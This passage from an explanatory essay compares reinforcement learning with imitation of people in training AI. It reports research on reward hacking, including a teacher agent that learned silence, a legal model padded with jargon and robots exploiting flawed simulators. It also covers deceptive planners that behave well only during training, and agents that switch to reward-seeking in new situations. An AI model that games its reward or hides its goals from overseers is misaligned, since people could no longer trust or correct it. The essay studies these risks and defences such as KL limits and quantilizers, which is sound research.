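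R1-Zero's solutions were often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The reward covered the answer and the basic layout, so nothing discouraged this. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek went back to using demonstrations, a few thousand of them, mainly to make the product more pleasant to use. Most of the reasoning in them came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek selected R1-Zero's correct attempts, then had people rewrite some in a more conversational style and a language model rewrite others in the same way.

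| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| Base model after training on the demonstrations | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| After RL on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| After fine-tuning on a wider range of examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1, after a final round of RL | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The demonstrations made the model much better at following instructions than R1-Zero, but worse at maths. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower maths score to the small number of examples, and RL made up most of the difference. R1 finished slightly ahead of R1-Zero on the AIME but well behind on a Chinese mathematics competition (78.8% against 88.1%). A reward for keeping to one language made the output more readable but slightly reduced performance. Most of the demonstrations weren't human solutions, so the table doesn't show whether human solutions would have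 limited the model.

### New solutions, or more reliable ones?

R1-Zero's base model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems with one attempt at each. It might have solved many more with repeated attempts, in which case RL would mainly have made it more reliable. Researchers investigate this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

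Suppose a base model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts at each problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | RL model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 45% |
| 5 | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The RL model looks much better with one attempt, but the base model can solve both problems if it has enough tries.

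Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL models with their base models on maths, programming and questions about images. The RL models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a large base model's pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, was about 9 points higher than the RL model's. During another training run, the success rate on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling. A base model could also solve nearly every AIME problem that its RL version solved.

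A model can also reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and this is more likely over hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the base model and the RL model each got 25 problems right. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the RL model for 23, so lucky guesses don't explain the base model's results on that set.

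Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would help. ProRL (prolonged RL), a 2025 project, reported that it did. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), ProRL's reported gains were largest where the starting model was weak.

A later test was less favourable. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) gave four RL models and their starting models 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems. None of the problems came from the training set of DeepScaleR, one of the RL models.

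| RL model | Size (parameters) | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | 11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| AceReason | 7 billion | 5.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 3.7 points | −0.1 points |

The two small models fell behind by more than chance would explain, but the two larger ones did not. Even the small models lost much less with many attempts than they gained with one.

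The results also depend on how much a model may write. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens on a different set of problems, DeepScaleR's starting model hit the limit in 31% of attempts, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR, and DeepScaleR stayed ahead at every k tested. With about 32,000 tokens, the starting model overtook DeepScaleR. Chen Yang also re-tested nine published RL models at the usual limits, including four from the study by Yue and colleagues. All four eventually fell behind their base models, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin, and that result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. However, tests of this size could easily miss small losses.

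RL had opposite effects on two AIME problems that ProRL's starting model solved equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After RL, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. On average, RL improved the models' performance on hard problems. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which an RL model kept giving the same wrong answer. Giving the model as many as 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from usually didn't help.

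Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, suggests how a model can lose a correct solution during RL. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that 16 attempts will all fail. GRPO's advantages are then all zero, so the rare solution gets no reinforcement, while training on other problems continues to change the network. Zhou's remedy keeps the model close to its base on problems like this and lets RL work normally where the base model succeeds often enough. This improved results with both one attempt and many. Yue and colleagues found that a KL penalty on every problem made pass@128 much lower without improving single attempts, so the choice of which problems to constrain may matter a lot.

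*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 RL models with their starting models on physics and maths, and divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, answering correctly more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. Where the starting model often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from finishing. Where it had enough tokens, most came from answering correctly more often. Newly solved problems, minus those the RL model could no longer solve, added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, 3.5% held up when Shan Yang generated more attempts or read the solutions.

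These starting models had already trained on long solutions from stronger models, which may have left RL less to discover. *AuXSpec* reports a clearer expansion in the range of problems a model can solve, on the more specialised task of writing formal statements of what a program should do. With 256 attempts, the RL model solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The starting model needed more than 256 attempts to match what the RL model did in 8, though it was still catching up and might have solved more with thousands of attempts.

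Other work from late 2026 supports the view of Yue and colleagues, though less strongly than its titles and headings suggest. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a training run that raised single-attempt success by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 scores equal 20 and 19 out of 30, so the fall could be as little as one problem. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues mathematically that gains on single attempts reduce performance at large k. However, its model of training is idealised, and neither *AuXSpec* nor Chen Yang's test of AceReason found such a reduction within the number of attempts they used.

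On this evidence, RL mostly makes language models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally, and sometimes adds new abilities. Greater reliability can still be very valuable. A model that solves a problem in 1 of 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, and the user would still have to recognise the right answer. Pass@k comparisons also measure a model against its own earlier version rather than against the people whose text it learned from. A base model's rare successes may already be better than what most of those people would have written.

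### Adding worked solutions to practice

If a model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning (RL) has no success to reinforce, but the model can still learn from someone else's solution. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. In Chen Yang's controlled training runs, four models trained by RL fell behind their base model at around 200 attempts per problem and were still behind at 4,096, while a model trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

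LUFFY, a 2025 method, mixes a stronger model's solutions with the learning model's own attempts during RL. If a group contains seven failed attempts and one correct demonstration, the average reward is 0.125, so the demonstration gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Without the demonstration, the average reward and all the advantages would be zero. When the model can solve the problem itself, its own successes earn the same reward as the demonstration, and it can keep its own method.

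In Chen Yang's tests, a small LUFFY model scored 11.8 points higher than its base model with one attempt and 2.5 points higher with 128. Some of this lead may come from a tight limit of about 3,000 tokens, which cut off the base model three times as often as the LUFFY model.

A more recent method uses far fewer demonstrations. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, repeat three steps:

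1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each problem, and the program sorts the problems by how many attempts it needs.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to 10 problems that the model can barely solve and 10 that are just out of reach. The model trains on these 20 solutions.
3. The model practises by RL on a range of problems hard enough to teach it something but easy enough for it to succeed sometimes.

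Across five models, three rounds raised pass@256 on maths tests by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. A few well-chosen solutions may therefore be enough to start practice on a new kind of problem. But the new ideas came at least partly from the teacher, so the models didn't discover everything themselves.

Hints haven't always worked so well. Shan Yang examined QuestA and KnowRL, two methods that give a model hints on hard problems during training. Newly solved problems accounted for at most 1.8 points of the methods' gains. In a separate small experiment, the model received the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved, but this gave no clear benefit over plain RL on new problems. The model still had to produce a successful attempt before RL could reinforce anything.

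### Losing alternative solutions

A model can also use its own successes as demonstrations. In one form of self-distillation, a copy of the model receives a correct attempt at the problem and acts as the teacher. The student model attempts the problem without that solution and learns to match the teacher's probability for each token. This gives much more detailed feedback than a single reward for the final answer.

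*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows that self-distillation can make a model lose good alternative solutions. Common solutions are more likely to become demonstrations, and a teacher that has just seen one tends to favour similar solutions. An unusual solution gets less support, even if it is equally correct.

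They compare the best possible policies under the two methods, each with a KL penalty towards the base model. Suppose two correct solutions have base probabilities of 60% and 40%, a ratio of 1.5. RL gives both the same reward, so in theory the ratio stays at 1.5. With self-distillation, it becomes

1.5 × e^(d/(1 + β))

where β is the strength of the penalty and d measures how much more the demonstrations favour the more common solution, on average. With d = 1 and β = 0, the ratio rises to 4.1, so the common solution now makes up 80% of the two.

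The team tested this with a small language model that had to find routes through a network of connected points. Several routes of different lengths led to the target. Self-distillation did well on single attempts, including in larger networks, but extra attempts rarely solved more problems. When the researchers broke some of the routes, the self-distilled model failed completely, while models that had learned more varied routes could still succeed. On four sets of science questions, self-distillation again beat RL on one attempt but gained less from extra attempts.

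RL can lose variety in practice too, even though its ideal policy wouldn't. In the network task, ordinary GRPO explored relatively few kinds of route until the team added a reward for attempts that differed from the others. Similarly, an agent that has learned only the way through the door will have no other route if someone locks it.

### The strongest models in late 2026

By late 2026, the strongest language models had solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. They had no written solutions to copy, so they have clearly outdone their human examples in parts of mathematics.

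It is harder to tell how much of this came from RL. A pass@k comparison requires the models from before and after RL, and the makers of the strongest models don't release them for others to run. DeepSeek disclosed R1-Zero's rewards, number of attempts and scores, but that model dates from early 2025 and is now far behind the best.

Guo and colleagues expect RL to take models beyond human ability wherever a program can reliably check the results. They found it much less reliable for tasks such as writing, where the reward has to come from another model, whose weaknesses the model in training may learn to exploit. For R1, they therefore used human-labelled examples for such tasks and limited RL with a reward model to the last 400 steps of training.

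## Is it safer to copy people than to improve on them?

DeepSeek kept its training with a reward model short because a system trained to raise an imperfect score may end up doing things nobody wants. A system that only copies people has no such score to raise, so some researchers think copying is the safer way to build very capable AI, even if the result performs somewhat worse. Others doubt that the copy would be faithful enough, or point out that people also do harm.

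### The case for copying

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, ask whether a very advanced imitator could cause human extinction. It would first have to gain control over all of humanity, which no person has ever done. It would then have to cause or allow extinction, which very few people would do. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a person, and training an imitator consists of removing such differences. The argument doesn't cover ordinary harms such as fraud, which a good imitator of a fraudster would commit.

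Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with RL agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than to act like humans. They think these RL agents could plausibly cause human extinction and want regulators to restrict them without burdening imitators.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments against their view. Most are about how some part of an imitator could take it over for its own ends. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an imitator of people who plan must be able to plan, and that a good planner might find that controlling people is the best way to achieve almost anything. Cohen and Hutter reply that producing a plan is different from carrying it out. A program that simulates someone planning to manufacture computers may work out which emails to send, but no computers get made unless something sends those emails. They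 add that the program only has to reproduce human planning, and people often plan a bit lazily.

Another argument is adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about other kinds of learning program. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until it predicts people well. One network could predict well by simulating people. Another could contain a planner with its own goal, whose plans take into account that training would change it if it predicted poorly. The planner would therefore predict well during training and pursue its goal once the system is in use. Nobody could tell the two networks apart by their behaviour in training.

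Cohen and Hutter first answer that nothing in an imitator's training would lead the planner to these beliefs. Each prediction ends with an output and an adjustment, so the planner doesn't need to represent a world that continues afterwards. Second, they argue that training would not preserve the planner. The network would still need a part that simulates people, and during training the planner would only approve that part's output every time. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training should put the planner's share of the network to better use. They admit that this second answer is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built, and neither side offers an experiment.

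### Copying the planner as well as the plan

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) suggests that imitating people could be risky because the network may learn to plan as well. A flexible network that favours simple explanations should learn something close to the process behind people's decisions, which includes planning, but it is unlikely to learn that process exactly. A person might plan a few weeks ahead and stop when the result is good enough, while the network might learn to plan without those limits. It might then seek power or resources as a means to its ends. Krueger is unsure how serious this risk is, and notes that small errors in the copy might be harmless.

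Krueger worries about superhuman planning, which may be simpler to describe than human planning, with all its shortcuts. Cohen and Hutter reply that the recordings rule it out, because nobody in them behaves that way. In the corridor, a program might start with the simple theory that the man always takes the shortest route, but his first walk refutes it, because he took 10 steps when 4 would have been enough. A theory that he plans like a person in most places and perfectly in a few could still fit the data, but Cohen and Hutter call it "curiously cumbersome".

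In *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion, Krueger called a version of this reply "a very good argument" but wasn't fully persuaded, because neural networks often seem to learn a general idea first and its exceptions later. A network might learn to plan before it learned to plan with human limits, and it would be dangerous in between. If so, it would matter a great deal when its developers first let it act.

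Other participants raised more practical objections. People may not be safe in extreme or unfamiliar situations, so faithful copies of them may not be either. Building a copy accurate enough to be safe might also take more data and computing power than building a dangerous agent, which could ignore most details of human behaviour. The safer system might then arrive too late to help.

### Dropping a precaution

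An agent needs a score to improve on people, and the available score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Suppose the man's corridor has a blind corner. He pauses there to look, which takes as long as one step, but he forgets on 10% of trips. Each trip without a pause has a 1% chance of a collision, which he would count as a loss of 500 points.

By his own standard, a trip with the pause scores −11 and a trip without it scores −10 − 5 = −15. But the agent's score counts only time, so skipping the pause looks like an improvement of 1 point. The table uses the earlier formula for an agent held close to a clone by a KL penalty of strength β.

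| Agent | Skips the pause | Average by the man's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 10% | −11.4 |
| Practises on time alone, β = 1 | 23% | −11.9 |
| Practises on time alone, β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | −15.0 |
| Practises on the man's full standard, no penalty | 0% | −11.0 |

Practice corrects his forgetfulness if the score is right, but removes the precaution if the score is wrong. A penalty weak enough to let an agent adopt a rare good action also lets it adopt the bad one of skipping the precaution. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes, but not in which direction.

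In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately created an extreme case. They trained a language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length, with a small KL penalty. Nothing in the reward depended on giving an answer. Accuracy fell from 50%, the level of guessing, to 7%. The model was meant to put its answer on the last line, but its responses grew until they hit the length limit, which cut that line off. The share of responses with a proper answer fell from 90% to 11%. Nobody would deploy such a crude reward, and a higher length limit might have saved many of the answers.

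### When choosing among copied actions goes wrong

Even a light form of refinement can have this problem. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, left a trained robot policy unchanged. At each decision, the policy proposed up to 75 short movements, a simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. They tested this on 60 simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each, and deliberately added errors to some versions of the simulator, such as misjudging where objects were.

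| How the robot chose | Completed the task safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no choice | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, flawed simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, choosing among proposals with a flawed simulator was still slightly better than not choosing. In some tasks, though, more proposals made the results worse. In one group of tasks near people, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75, and rule-breaking rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues selected these cases because they showed the effect strongly, so they aren't typical.

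The more movements the robot can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them looks good only because of an error. With noisy object positions, unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidate movements to 161 with 75, even when the robot could choose only movements the simulator predicted to be safe. Choosing at random among the high-scoring movements, favoring the better ones, helped in some conditions. It raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly.

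An error in a score does harm only if it favours particular behaviour, as when the score ignores collisions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every action, which is harmless to optimise because it still ranks the actions correctly.

### How far can an agent push a learned reward?

When developers can't write down a score, they often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model optimises a reward learned this way. The true quality of its answers at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off or fell, while the learned reward kept rising.

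Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data. In their simplified model, the true gain over the starting policy is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. Suppose p is 1. With 1,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6, so a KL divergence above 7.6 can't raise the bound and risks exploiting errors in the reward. With a million comparisons, the figure is 14.5. A thousand times as much data therefore doesn't even double the useful divergence, and it raises the maximum gain by only 38%.

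Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by using a large reward model in place of people and training smaller models on its choices. The results closely matched the shape the formula predicted. Real people may be less consistent than a reward model, and their judgements may have other faults.

Developers can also collect new feedback on the improved model's answers and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

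The KL penalty does help. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty was unnecessary when the reward model was trained to be pessimistic so that it wouldn't overrate unfamiliar answers.

### A limit tied to an uncertain copy

RL kept close to a copied policy seems to offer the benefits of both copying and improving, because a KL limit rules out any action to which the copied policy gives zero probability. Limits based on some other measures of distance are much weaker. If an agent only had to keep every probability within one percentage point of the person's, it could cause a disaster 1% of the time even if the person never would.

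The weakness is that the reference is only an estimate of the person. Suppose someone would never press a certain red button, and has walked past it 1,000 times. A cautious imitator might put the chance of a press at about 1 in 1,000. This is a good estimate by the standard of behaviour cloning, because the KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.001. An agent that always pressed the button would have a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from the imitator, so a limit of 7 would allow it even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

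Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that this problem can be severe in new situations. Their imitator is an idealised one that considers every computer program that could describe the demonstrators. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, and adjusts the weights as it sees what people do. The proof goes as follows:

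1. Take any program that fits the demonstrators' behaviour so far.
2. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the corridor lights turning green.
3. Write a second program that behaves like the first until this event, and then does whatever earns close to the highest possible reward.
4. The second program needs only some extra code to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions. If this takes n bits, the second program starts with at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the first.
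5. The lights have never been green, so both programs have made the same predictions. No recording can have changed the ratio of their weights.
6. Every program that fits has a partner of this kind. When the lights turn green, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ to a complete switch to seeking reward.
7. An agent that makes this switch has a total KL divergence of at most about n ln 2 from the imitator, however long it carries on.

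Suppose n is 100. An imitator that acted on its own predictions would almost never switch, since 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is less than one in a billion billion billion. But an RL agent looks for whatever increases its reward. With β = 0.1, switching incurs a one-time penalty of 0.1 × 100 × ln 2, or 6.9 points. If the agent's new behaviour brings just 0.001 more reward per step, it makes up the penalty in about 7,000 steps. So Cohen and Hutter's "cumbersome" explanations, though harmless in a pure imitator, can matter when an optimiser uses that imitator as its reference.

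More recordings help very little. They make simple events that have never happened harder to find, but the theorem shows that this happens extremely slowly. The paper compares this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

The theorem shows that a harmful policy can satisfy the limit, not that training will find one. The result is also a concern only if the highest reward comes from behaviour people don't want, for example if the agent could interfere with the system that sets its reward. If the reward accurately reflected what people want, the same loophole would let the agent improve on its demonstrators.

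### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues looked for the effect in a real system using Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student. An agent that started from the same model played the teacher, and it earned more reward when a small sentiment program rated the student's replies as more positive. The team built the agent so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral in each conversation could not exceed a fixed limit of either 10 or 20.

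The agent learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher often got an empty reply from the student, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20, the agent used much of its allowance early on to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the allowance. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into each conversation. With a limit of 10, it did this less completely.

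A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000 has a divergence of about 10. The researchers doubt that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, Mixtral assigned the silence a higher probability than it has among people, and the agent exploited this. In longer conversations with the same total limit, empty replies were about as common as in shorter ones with a limit of 10 and more common with a limit of 20, even though the average divergence per word was lower.

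GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and chose the original model's conversation over that of the agent with a limit of 20 in 89% of pairs, and over that of the agent with a limit of 10 in 85%.

This supports part of the theory, because the agent steered its reference towards a simple behaviour that people would rarely show, while staying within a fairly tight limit. But the theorem relies on a behaviour being simple because it earns a high reward, and that was not why silence was simple. A rude teacher is also much less serious than a catastrophe. The results come from one older model, one crude reward and six training runs, after the team discarded a seventh in which the agent had learned too little.

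### Asking when unsure

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using a different imitator as the reference, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and, for each action, uses the lowest probability that any of them gives. It therefore underestimates the probability of every action, and it asks for help with the remaining probability.

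| | Turn left | Turn right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | |
| Model C | 75% | 25% | |
| Imitator | 60% | 25% | 15% |

In a new situation, one model might be certain that the person would go left and another certain that the person would go right. The imitator would then give both actions zero probability and always ask for help. As long as the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. If the person would never press a red button, the imitator gives pressing it zero probability, and no agent with a finite KL divergence from this imitator can press it.

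A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier models. If the true model has a starting weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α is therefore safer, but it keeps more models in the set and leads to more questions.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on an invented travel agency whose three clients want restaurant recommendations. The imitator considered about half a million models of the employee it was copying. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which included a client request, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The paper also proves that questions become rarer over time, but its limit for this example is a number with about 50 digits, which is too large to help predict how many questions to expect.

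The toy example was easy because the true model was among those considered. A real person may not match any model the program considers, and nobody knows how to run this method, or a faithful approximation of it, on a large language model. Someone also has to be available to answer for as long as the system runs, and, as with DAgger, that person's ability limits the quality of the answers.

The rule that keeps the agent safe also limits its performance. If the agent can never do what the person never would, it can't discover the route through the door. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues expect their approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance", since an agent can still choose the best of what people might do, but they acknowledge that it could limit what a more capable system achieves.

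### Copied mistakes do harm too

Copying people also carries risks. Khattar and colleagues' robot broke safety rules more often when it followed its copied policy than when it used an accurate simulator to choose among that policy's proposals, and the clone in the corridor risks a collision whenever it fails to pause. Improvement can make such an agent safer or more dangerous, depending on whether its score penalises collisions.

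Copying people also limits the good a system can do. *When to use quantilization*, an online essay, notes that imitating human reasoning could produce systems that think much faster than people, but not better. Many fast copies of a good researcher could still achieve a lot, but they would share that researcher's blind spots and might not find a treatment or a proof that no person would think of.

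### Choosing from the better part of human behaviour

A quantilizer is a compromise between copying people and optimising. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). The quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by a proxy score, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often people take them. It picks from the best-scoring tenth when q is 10%, and imitates people when q is 100%.

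The quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was among people, so if people's actions cause an average hidden loss of k, the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most k/q. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and one human action in 1,000 causes a hidden loss of 1,000 points, so k = 1.

| Share chosen from (q) | Average proxy score | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed result |
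|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| 32% | 16.8 | 3.1 | 13.7 |
| 10% | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| 1% | 19.9 | 100 | −80.1 |

Here a mild preference for high scores is better than imitation, but a strong one could be far worse. Finding the best q requires some idea of k, which the proxy leaves out by definition.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization has the best guarantee when the hidden part of the reward can be very bad but not very good, as with accidents. If the hidden loss from any action has a known limit, either imitating or fully optimising has a better guarantee. If the hidden part can be extremely good or extremely bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee. Carey also shows that when actions vary continuously, an agent can lose its guarantee by settling on the single action that best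 balances score and closeness. The RL Token robot balanced score against closeness to its VLA in a broadly similar way, which let it discover the useful wiggle but would not have ruled out a harmful one.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations and misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an RL agent learned to lean over and fall. The quantilizers beat the RL agents on true performance in all three tasks. A quantilizer choosing from the top 1% also did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The programs had to learn from a limited number of recordings, and choosing only the best leaves fewer.

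A quantilizer could draw its actions from a language model trained only on human text. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling many responses from such a model and picking at random among the highest-scoring. But risks can multiply when a quantilizer makes many separate choices. If each daily choice can make an action ten times as likely, a harmful five-day sequence can become 100,000 times as likely.

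Choosing whole plans instead of single steps avoids this multiplication, but makes rare improvements hard to reach. Suppose a clone of the man would take the door route once in 10,000 trips. A quantilizer with q = 10% would take it at most once in 1,000. To take it every time, the quantilizer would need q = 1/10,000. But with that setting, it could also choose an equally rare route with a hidden danger every time, if the proxy ranked that route first.
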